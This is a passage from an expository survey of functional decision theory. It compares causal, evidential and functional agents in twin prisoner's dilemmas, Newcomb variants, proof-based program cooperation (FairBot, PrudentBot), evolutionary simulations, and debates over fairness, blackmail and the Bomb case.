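The approach can fail if the dependence jumps, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for people who were completely certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-location makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The approach is also demanding when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. They suggest that the agent might then identify with anything that is sure to match her behavior. In Death in Damascus, a causal agent would have to take seriously the possibility that she is the entry in Death's appointment book that predicts where she will go.

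## Games between agents that reason alike

An agent's payoff can depend on someone who reasons as she does, even if nobody is making predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The twins sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Both know that they weigh the same considerations in the same way. The agent's own payoffs are:

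| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent treats her twin's choice as fixed. Defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin chooses, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. A functional agent asks what choice the reasoning she shares with her twin should lead to. Each gets $1,000,000 if it leads to cooperating and $1,000 if it leads to defecting, so she also cooperates.

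The twins need not be perfect copies. Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Then

Cooperate: m × $1,000,000

Defect: m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − m × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better when 2,000,000 × m > 1,001,000, or m > 0.5005, which is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are versions of the same problem.

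### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis redescribes the prisoner's dilemma so that defecting means taking a transparent box containing $1,000. Each prisoner also gets an opaque box containing $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 behind. The payoffs are the same as those in the table. As in Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can take a sure $1,000 and may also get a million that her choice does not affect. Here the million depends on the other prisoner's choice rather than on a predictor's forecast of her own.

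Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into the prisoner's dilemma in stages. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one has to believe the forecast either. A machine could fill the box according to the outcome of some process that would have justified a prediction. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica could be an exact duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a poor likeness that predicts her choice only slightly better than chance. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

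The probability of a match may depend on what the agent does, so Lewis averages the agent's probability of a match if she takes the $1,000 and her probability of a match if she doesn't. The evidential and causal answers conflict when this average exceeds (1 + r) / 2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With r = 0.001, the threshold is 0.5005. If 95 percent of defectors meet another defector, for example, cooperating has the higher evidential value even if only 6 percent of cooperators meet another cooperator ($60,000 against $51,000). Below the threshold, the prisoner should defect according to both theories.

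The argument shows that one-boxers should cooperate with players who are enough like them and that two-boxers should defect, but not which of them is right. Lewis would defect even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did.

### How alike the players must be

A functional agent has reason to cooperate only if the other player's choice matches hers because both run the same decision procedure, however often their choices match. Suppose that the other player runs her procedure with probability d, and otherwise cooperates with some probability that doesn't depend on it. If her procedure returns "cooperate" instead of "defect", the other player's probability of cooperating rises by d. Cooperating therefore brings her an expected d × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she cooperates when d > 0.001.

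This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, since Lewis's average in this model is (1 + d) / 2. It means that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared procedure is enough. The figure is this low only because the payoffs are so lopsided. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) uses payoffs of 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 1 when one player defects on the other. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 3 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 6, so d has to be above 0.5 and the average rate of matching above 0.75.

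Topper calculates that a functional agent should cooperate with someone whose decisions are "80% correlated" with hers, since she would get 5.8 instead of 5.2. This assumes the whole correlation comes from the decision procedure. If it came from a shared upbringing instead, she would disregard it and defect, just as she disregards the correlation when Newcomb's predictor looks only at eye color.

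However, the players need to share only the reasoning that settles this one choice. They could differ in memories, tastes and abilities. The harder task is to assign a value to d without a full theory of when two procedures are similar enough to count.

### Ten voters

In an example with more players, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. A functional agent who knows that the others reason as she does expects that if she votes, they all will, and she will gain $999,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, ten causal agents would stay at home unless already convinced that the others would vote.

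This overstates how convinced a causal agent has to be. If v is her probability that all nine others will vote, she votes when v × $1,000,000 > $1,000, or v > 0.001. If she thinks each of the nine will vote with probability q, independently of the rest, she votes when q⁹ > 0.001, or q > 0.46. At q = 0.5, voting gains her $953 on average. Unlike cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, voting is better for her if all the others do it too, so a group of causal agents can settle on voting and have no reason to stop. But they can equally well settle on staying at home, and CDT gives them no reason to prefer the better of the two.

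Topper extends the reasoning to real elections. A causal agent considers the tiny chance that her vote will decide the result. When a functional agent imagines staying home, she also imagines the people most like her staying home, and these are probably the people whose votes she most wants.

### A thousand volunteers

In these examples, everyone who reasons alike should do the same thing. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, November 2026) presents a puzzle about agents who need to do different things. There are 1,000 identical agents, who decide deterministically, see the same things and can't communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. Volunteers get nothing. Each agent cares only about her own payoff.

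Since the agents all choose alike, either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody does and everyone gets nothing. All three theories recommend not volunteering. If the agents could toss biased coins, they would do best to each volunteer with a probability of about 0.7 percent, earning about $992,000 on average.

Suppose that each agent also learns her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. The numbers don't affect the payoffs, but they let one agent volunteer while the rest do not. The best plan is for only the agent with a particular number to volunteer, and this plan is worth about $999,000 to an agent who doesn't yet know her number. Causal and evidential agents still refuse, because an agent who knows her number can only lose a dollar by volunteering.

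What a functional agent does depends on whether she chooses an act or a policy. Suppose she has number 7 and asks only what number 7 should do. If she conditions on her number, volunteering costs her a dollar and brings her nothing. If she keeps the probabilities she had before she saw it, as FDT's formula requires, having number 7 volunteer looks excellent as long as nobody else will, because she had only one chance in a thousand of being number 7 and would otherwise have collected $1,000,000. But every other agent can reason the same way about her own number. If they all expect no other volunteers, they all volunteer, and if they all expect one, nobody does. loops does not settle how this version of FDT behaves, but tentatively suggests that it never volunteers.

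An agent who chooses a policy compares complete plans, such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". There are 1,000 equally good plans of this kind, and FDT as published has no rule for choosing between them. But agents with exactly the same deterministic procedure will break the tie in the same way, so exactly one of them volunteers. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer to define FDT over policies, and that the difference matters only when there are several agents, as there are here.

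The solution is fragile because two groups of functional agents with different tie-breaking rules could produce two volunteers or none. It also requires the chosen agent to pay a dollar for other people's benefit, although she cares only about herself. Her reason for paying, as in counterfactual mugging, is that she would have gained if her number had been different. An agent who already knows that the tie-breaking rule would choose her has no selfish reason to adopt FDT.

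### Cooperation by proof

Computer programs can avoid some of the uncertainty about who reasons alike by reading each other's code. In the 1980s, game theorists described a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program form what Moshe Tennenholtz later called a "program equilibrium", in which neither player could gain by switching to a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the two defect on each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* imagines communities whose slightly different versions of the program defect on each other for the same reason.

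A program could instead predict its opponent's move by simulating the opponent. If the opponent also works by simulation, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever finishes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs to avoid this regress. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

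It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each is looking for a proof about the other. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it also proves S itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
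2. From the two programs' code, arithmetic proves that A is true if there is a proof of B, and that B is true if there is a proof of A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield proofs of both parts. So arithmetic proves that if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are true.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

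The two programs cooperate, although mutual defection might seem equally consistent, because each searches for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

The argument depends on what the programs compute, not on how they are written. FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different axioms. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a FairBot that only checks proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power.

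FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot uses a stronger set of axioms, which includes the assumption that the axioms used in the first proof are consistent. Without this assumption, it couldn't prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot, so it wouldn't cooperate with a copy of itself.

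| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The check on a third party is necessary. Barasz and colleagues study "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. They show that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot would, so the agent must treat the two alike.

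No program does best against every opponent, since an opponent can reward or punish anything it finds in the code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues also stress that their setting is artificial, since the programs exchange code perfectly and their searches may be intractable. They say their theorems show that a more advanced decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

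FairBot and PrudentBot are not functional agents either. They follow fixed rules and never compare payoffs. A causal agent choosing a program to play for her would be happy to submit FairBot against another FairBot, because the opponent would read her program's code, so her choice would cause it to cooperate. The proofs show that different programs can depend on each other exactly, as FDT requires, but not that an agent should reason as FDT recommends once it is in the game.

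### Searching for both answers at once

Two posts from late 2026 try to improve on FairBot, which defects whenever it fails to find a proof. The first, transhumanist_atom_understander's *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 28), proposes that a program search for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and act on whichever it finds first. The difficulty is defining these two statements. The post's first attempt cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, but it runs forever against DefectBot because it never finds either proof. The post calls this a dead end.

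Five days later, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, presented a program that does decide to defect. It cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and it defects if a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. Another argument from Löb's theorem shows that it cooperates with itself. It defects against DefectBot but also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it makes the same choices as FairBot and lacks PrudentBot's advantage. The author found the two conditions by a brute-force search and has no independent rationale for them.

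### An evolutionary simulation

Topper tested FDT by letting agents with different rules compete and reproduce. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1, the 10,000 agents were divided equally among functional agents, Cooperators and Defectors. The Defectors represented CDT, since a selfish causal agent always defects in this game. Before each game, every agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90 percent of the time.

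In each generation, the program paired the agents at random 100 times. It then copied 1 percent of them, favoring those with high payoffs, removed 1 percent, favoring those with low payoffs, and gave 0.1 percent a new type at random. Functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another functional agent. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When Defectors began with a large majority, functional agents still took over, but only because random changes of type kept adding to their numbers. Without these changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

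When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, functional agents always defected and did no better than Defectors. They began to win when it was right about 65 percent of the time. This threshold follows from the payoffs. Cooperating subtracts 3 from an agent's payoff, and adds 6 if the opponent is also functional and has also received the "functional" signal, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of such an opponent is above one half. Once the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, the signal must be right about 64 percent of the time to meet that condition.

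Topper's second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99 percent of the time. Functional agents took over quickly, even when the population began with none. With random prizes and a random accuracy above one half, they quickly came to dominate in three of six runs.

In the third game, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the best guess was the one closest to two thirds of the average. The population began with equal numbers of functional agents, causal agents and agents who guessed at random. In the first round, functional agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and causal agents guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78 percent functional and 22 percent causal.

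This last result comes from a handicap Topper gave the causal agents, who ignore one another when they estimate the average. Topper's reason was that they regard their own guesses as independent of other causal agents' guesses. But a causal agent can believe that her guess has no effect on other people's and still predict theirs accurately. If the causal agents had predicted one another's guesses accurately in the first round, both types would have correctly guessed 20. Topper acknowledges that the model of causal agents in this game is "perhaps rather shallow".

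The prisoner's dilemma is fairer to CDT, but it doesn't test FDT's reasoning either. The functional agents shared the same code and knew it, so the dependence between their choices was built into the design. A simple rule of cooperating with agents that seem to be of one's own type would have produced the same behavior and spread just as well. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, but evidential agents who treated their choices as evidence about one another's would also have cooperated. The simulation does show that conditional cooperation can spread among agents who recognize each other slightly better than chance.

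Topper also notes that, oddly, functional agents defect whenever the signal is wrong, even if everyone is a functional agent and they know it must be wrong. They average 6.7 points a game, whereas ignoring the signal would earn them 7. They do worse because, like the agents with serial numbers, they choose an act for each observation separately.

### Causal agents who care about each other

People often cooperate in situations like these, but FDT is not the only possible explanation. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests changing what agents want instead of how they decide. Its example is a prisoner called Twinky, whose clone faces the same charge. They serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Under CDT, a Twinky who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own should stay silent if she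 thinks her clone might do the same. If she is sure the clone will confess, the two serve ten years in total whatever she does. The essay credits the general idea to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

With the million-dollar payoffs, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, whatever the other player does. A causal agent cooperates if she values the other player's money more than a thousandth as much as her own. A selfish functional agent cooperates if the probability that the other player runs her procedure is more than one in a thousand. With Topper's payoffs, both thresholds are one half. So when two people cooperate, we can't tell from that alone whether they care about each other or think their choices are linked.

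A causal agent who cares about everyone cooperates even with a stranger who is certain to defect. Topper's Cooperators did the same, and they fared worst. To do well in a mixed population, the causal agent would have to care mainly about people who would treat her well in return. A selfish functional agent, by contrast, defects against any stranger whose choice doesn't depend on her own decision procedure.

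Concern for others also doesn't solve every coordination problem. If the ten voters valued one another's money as much as their own, each would vote if she thought the others were at least 36 percent likely to vote, rather than at least 46 percent, but they could still all stay at home. The thousand identical agents would each be willing to volunteer if nobody else would, but they would need a convention to settle who should.

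Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, offers another explanation. Two prisoners acting together can cause the outcome that both prefer, although neither can cause it alone. Hurley thinks that cooperation is attractive because of this collective power, and that one-boxing appeals to people because they naturally but wrongly assume they have a similar power in Newcomb's problem.

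A causal agent who cares about others still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where leaving the $1,000 behind helps nobody. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result because such situations "practically never" arise in a world like ours. Lewis thought they were common, because he regarded prisoner's dilemmas as Newcomb problems and found them "deplorably common in real life". But a prisoner's dilemma always involves another person whom the agent might care about.

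## What it means for one decision rule to do better than another

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for FDT, but they think the others depend on the argument from payoffs. For instance, the fact that causal agents would pay to bind themselves in advance counts against CDT only because binding themselves would get them more utility. They also ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. If she would get more of what she wants by following FDT, they say, it would be odd to call another theory correct and then hide its textbooks from her in case they persuaded her.

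What an agent ends up with depends partly on what she does and partly on the situations she faces. Someone known for refusing blackmail may do very badly when a blackmailer strikes, but meet few blackmailers. Whether functional agents do better than others depends on how we count the situations they avoid.

### The argument from riches

The evidentialist's taunt to two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", can be set out as an argument:

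1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000.
2. All of them want money, and all of them choose in the same position.
3. If people in the same position want the same thing, and one way of choosing reliably gets them more of it, that way of choosing is more rational.
4. So it is more rational to take one box.

Causal theorists accept premise 1 but not premise 2. Most one-boxers face a box B that holds a million dollars, and most two-boxers face an empty one. The two-boxer takes all the money in front of her, while the one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, the predictor rewards irrationality, and we shouldn't think less of a rational person because she found box B empty.

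They reply that one could say this about any successful rule. A predictor could pay only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which says to take whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Those people would get rich, but nobody would think well of the rule, because we already know that it does badly almost everywhere else. EDT's record in the smoking lesion problem might likewise be a reason to discount its success in Newcomb's problem. They argue that FDT has no such record, so a causal theorist who calls its success a reward for irrationality is assuming what she has to prove. They add that the alphabetical predictor pays people for using a particular rule, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone expected to take one box, whatever their reasons.

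This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't save premise 2. One-boxers and two-boxers were all in the same position if a person's position includes only what she knows, but they were mostly in different positions if it also includes the contents of box B, since different prizes were available to them.

### Dominance

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between maximizing expected utility and avoiding dominated acts, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still describes it this way. When CDT and EDT were the only candidates and each seemed to lose money in some cases, dominance was a natural way to choose between them. Dominance favors taking both boxes.

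As with Mount Olympus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every theory has its own version of dominance. In Newcomb's problem, a functional theorist can divide up the possibilities by whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is perfect, only the middle column is possible, and one-boxing dominates. If she is right 99 percent of the time, neither act dominates, and a functional agent has to weigh the two columns by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an evidential version, on which an act "dominates" another if it has the higher conditional expected utility, so that refraining dominates smoking in the smoking lesion problem. This only restates EDT. Still, the table supports their main point, because the causal theorist needs a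 reason to divide the possibilities by what is in the box rather than by whether the predictor is right.

They go further and accuse causal theorists of imagining that an agent's act changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether anyone holds this view. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returns "one box" too. This is possible as long as the predictor can be wrong. If Schwarz is right, the causal test for dominance is coherent, though it still isn't neutral.

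Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject the causal dominance principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, they give counterexamples to it and argue for two-boxing from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

### Fair problems

No theory can do best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and her payoff depends only on what she does or would do in that problem, not on how she reaches her decision. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

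In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this definition has a flaw. Suppose a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, sits in another room. Each player presses a red or a blue button and pays a $1,000 fine if she presses the same one as the copy. (The buttons and the fine are invented for this report.) Fiona always pays, because she and the copy decide alike. Carl, who follows CDT, may avoid the fine. The fine depends only on which button a player presses, so the game seems to meet the definition, but it is obviously rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her fines with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

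Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests a setting in which unfair problems can't arise. A single-player extensive-form game is a tree showing chance events, the player's choices, what she knows when she makes them, and her payoff at the end of each branch. Her payoff can't depend on how she reaches her decisions. To put the button game into this form for Fiona, we would have to draw the copy's move as a second instance of the player's own decision. Any player would then have to act differently from herself to avoid the fine, so everyone would pay it. But as Demski says, these trees don't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts.

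Critics doubt that Newcomb's problem is fair. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a box that contains a million dollars only if a predictor expects you to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, since the new box pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz's more serious complaint is that the definition relies on the words "depends on". A causal theorist can say that a payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control when she chooses. An evidentialist can say that evidential dependence is the kind that matters, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz acknowledges a reading on which functional agents get more in many fair problems over the long run, but he thinks this reading is tailored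 to FDT.

### Two ways to keep score

Schwarz distinguishes two measures of success. One is an agent's payoff on the spot, which is what she gets once she is in a given situation. The other is her average payoff, which also accounts for how often her disposition gets her into that situation. *coherent care* draws a related distinction, using "decision-point" for an agent's subjective state together with the acts open to her and reserving "decision problem" for something else. Standard decision theory judges success by the payoff on the spot. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, says that the standard theory requires agents to privilege the perspective of the time of decision.

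The two measures give opposite rankings in what Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, their problem about a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Suppose again that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of people who would refuse, and that she always recognizes people who would pay. Among 10,000 people of each kind, the results are:

| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
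|---|---|---|
| Number who get a demand | 10,000 | 9 |
| Loss for each person who gets one | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Average loss | $1,000 | $900 |

Everyone who gets a demand is $999,000 better off paying, as causal and evidential agents do. But people who refuse, as functional agents do, lose $100 less on average when those who never get a demand are counted too. Refusing does better on average as long as the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1 percent, the ratio of the payment to the damage.

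The payoff on the spot is itself ambiguous, because people can disagree about what makes two situations the same. We might compare agents for whom all the facts upstream of the act are the same, whether or not they know those facts. Or we might compare agents who merely have the same evidence. Together with the average payoff, this makes three ways to keep score:

| What we hold fixed | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail |
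|---|---|---|---|
| Everything upstream of the act | Two-boxers do better | Refusers do better | Payers do better |
| Only what the agent knows | One-boxers do better | Payers do better | Payers do better |
| Nothing she has learned in the problem | One-boxers do better | Refusers do better | Refusers do better |

The winners are the agents who follow CDT in the top row, EDT in the middle row, and FDT in the bottom row. Each theory therefore gets the most utility by its own method of comparison, so the claim that one of them "wins" is uninformative until we know which agents are being compared.

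The comments on Schwarz's essay include an example. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid $20 only because she had worked out that under FDT he should return the $9, and that otherwise she would have paid him $10. If Fred follows FDT, he gives her the $9 and keeps $11, which is $1 more than he would have had if he were the kind of person who refuses. But he already has the $20 and could keep all of it.

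### The one-dollar blackmailer

In Schwarz's case, the demand is much smaller. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it quiet for $1. She is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone in the future. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive such demands, but he considers that irrelevant once you have received one. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

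One defender of FDT answered in 2022 that a functional agent would pay if the demand was small enough, and that the theory specifies how small, given a precise account of the blackmailer's mistakes. The threshold is again the ratio of the payment to the damage. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 has the better average outcome only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. Nobody has met a blackmailer that accurate, which may be one reason refusing seems so foolish. Schwarz replied that his objection needs only a possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough, and the defender's answer doesn't rule one out.

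Another defender argued that you can't assume you are real when you face the demand, because you might be a hypothetical version of yourself whose choice determines whether the real you gets blackmailed. Schwarz finds this unclear, since he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

As with the prisoner and her clone, he would rather change what an agent wants than how she decides. An agent who follows causal decision theory but is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse, so blackmailers will leave her alone. But defenders of FDT are asking what an agent should do if she cares only about her money and her reputation.

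### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that he wouldn't exist, and he would rather have a miserable life than none. Schwarz concludes that a man who follows FDT has children and is miserable, while one who follows causal decision theory stays childless and has a much better life.

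FDT's advice depends on the numbers. Suppose that a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10, and never existing 0 (invented figures), and let s be the probability that his father's choice came from the same decision procedure as his own. Assume that his father would otherwise have had him anyway. Then

Have children: 10

Don't have children: (1 − s) × 100

A functional agent has children only if s is above 0.9. Even then, he does better only if the average includes a zero for each person who was never born. Among people who exist, the childless have lives worth 100 and parents have lives worth 10. In mechanical blackmail, it seems reasonable to count the people who never get a demand, because they exist and keep their money, but it is much less clear that people who never exist should count.

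Some defenders of FDT say the story is inconsistent. If every father needed the same reason to have children, the chain of ancestors could never have started, because someone without an FDT father would have chosen not to have children. Schwarz answers that he claimed only that the son has reason to think his father faced the same choice, not that the father did.

In January 2022 a commenter gave what seems to be a better reply, that the case gives the two agents different options. The causal agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the functional agent chooses between a miserable life and probably no life at all. This is the same problem as in the button game, because the father in the story is related to Fiona but not to Carl. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as his child, most of the causal agents would never have been born. The reply makes the comparison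 more even, but it gives no reason for a man who already exists to make himself miserable.

### Bomb

MacAskill proposes a test, called Guaranteed Payoffs, that he thinks any decision theory should pass. It requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff. To show that FDT fails the test, he gives an example in which the agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn her to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box and therefore put a bomb in the left.

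According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box even though the agent can see a bomb in it. This is because, if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have chosen left too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100.

Demski accepts that FDT recommends this, and defends it by evaluating the agent's policy from the beginning of the problem. On average, a policy of taking the left box costs the agent the dollar value of her life divided by a trillion trillion, while a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. The left box is therefore the better policy unless her life is worth more to her than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. He compares an agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor and loses. She has been extraordinarily unlucky, but the bet was still good. He would accept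 a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for an agent who was certain of everything before the problem began.

The comparison is incomplete because a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, while the agent in Bomb can still take the right box and live. Demski's argument also depends on the claim that the agent should keep to a good policy even when she knows that it has failed and that keeping to it will kill her, which MacAskill denies.

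Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent could plan to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it contains a bomb. This plan would almost always save her $100, and would otherwise save her life, so even an updateless agent would adopt it. The conflict arises only if the simulation saw a bomb too, because an agent who sees one might then be the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should apparently take the right box, since nothing she does as a simulation can benefit her, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world and gives no special weight to the person choosing. The commenter thinks this is a problem if the theory is meant for people, who may well be selfish in this way.

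*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes the same point against defenders who say that the agent might be simulated. The essay stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious can be sure that she is real. It also describes a case in which a predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and wakes only the people he expects to cut off one of their legs thirty years later, for no benefit. His forecasts are 99.9 percent accurate. According to the essay, someone who has been awake for thirty years clearly shouldn't cut off her leg, but the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which many people would pay the driver. They may pay for moral reasons, but if waking up is worth far more than a leg, anyone who would pay for FDT's reason has to explain why losing a leg is different from losing $1,000.

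### Acts and dispositions

MacAskill lists several things that Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that FDT gets the most utility. Sometimes they are asking how much an agent would get on average if she faced a problem repeatedly, and sometimes how much she would get in situations other than her own. Most often, he thinks, they are asking which theory would get an agent the most over her lifetime if she used it to make decisions. That question is about the best decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are meant to be accounts of what makes an act rational. Chess illustrates the difference, since a player wins by checkmating the opponent's king but would play badly if she thought about nothing else.

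MacAskill doubts that FDT is the procedure that works best. Which one does depends on what the world is like, and in a world where people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, almost any other theory would be better. The best procedure for people is a collection of rough rules, because no human brain could carry out the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment. MacAskill would hope that a daughter facing Newcomb's problem followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the opaque box, but CDT if he could see into it and she couldn't. A parent's hope therefore depends on what the parent knows, and can't show which theory is correct.

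He suggests keeping CDT and applying it to everything, including acts, rules and character. An agent could then hold that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, and also that it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, if other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly.

Demski replies that updateless decision theory has a clear standard of success, which is a policy's expected utility before the agent observes anything. MacAskill had objected that this standard would make someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches eat one even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. But "eat whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and it has a higher expected utility than "eat avocado whatever happens", so an updateless agent who learns that she prefers hummus will eat hummus.

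Demski also denies that the three theories are in the same position, because causal and evidential agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often pick FDT over their own, whereas a functional agent would keep hers. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) made the same claim for a forerunner of FDT, writing that evidential and causal agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to accept a theory of rational choice under which its followers should abandon it as soon as possible. Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that consequence of CDT. MacAskill can accept it too, because on his view it is another case where the best disposition leads to acts that are not the best.

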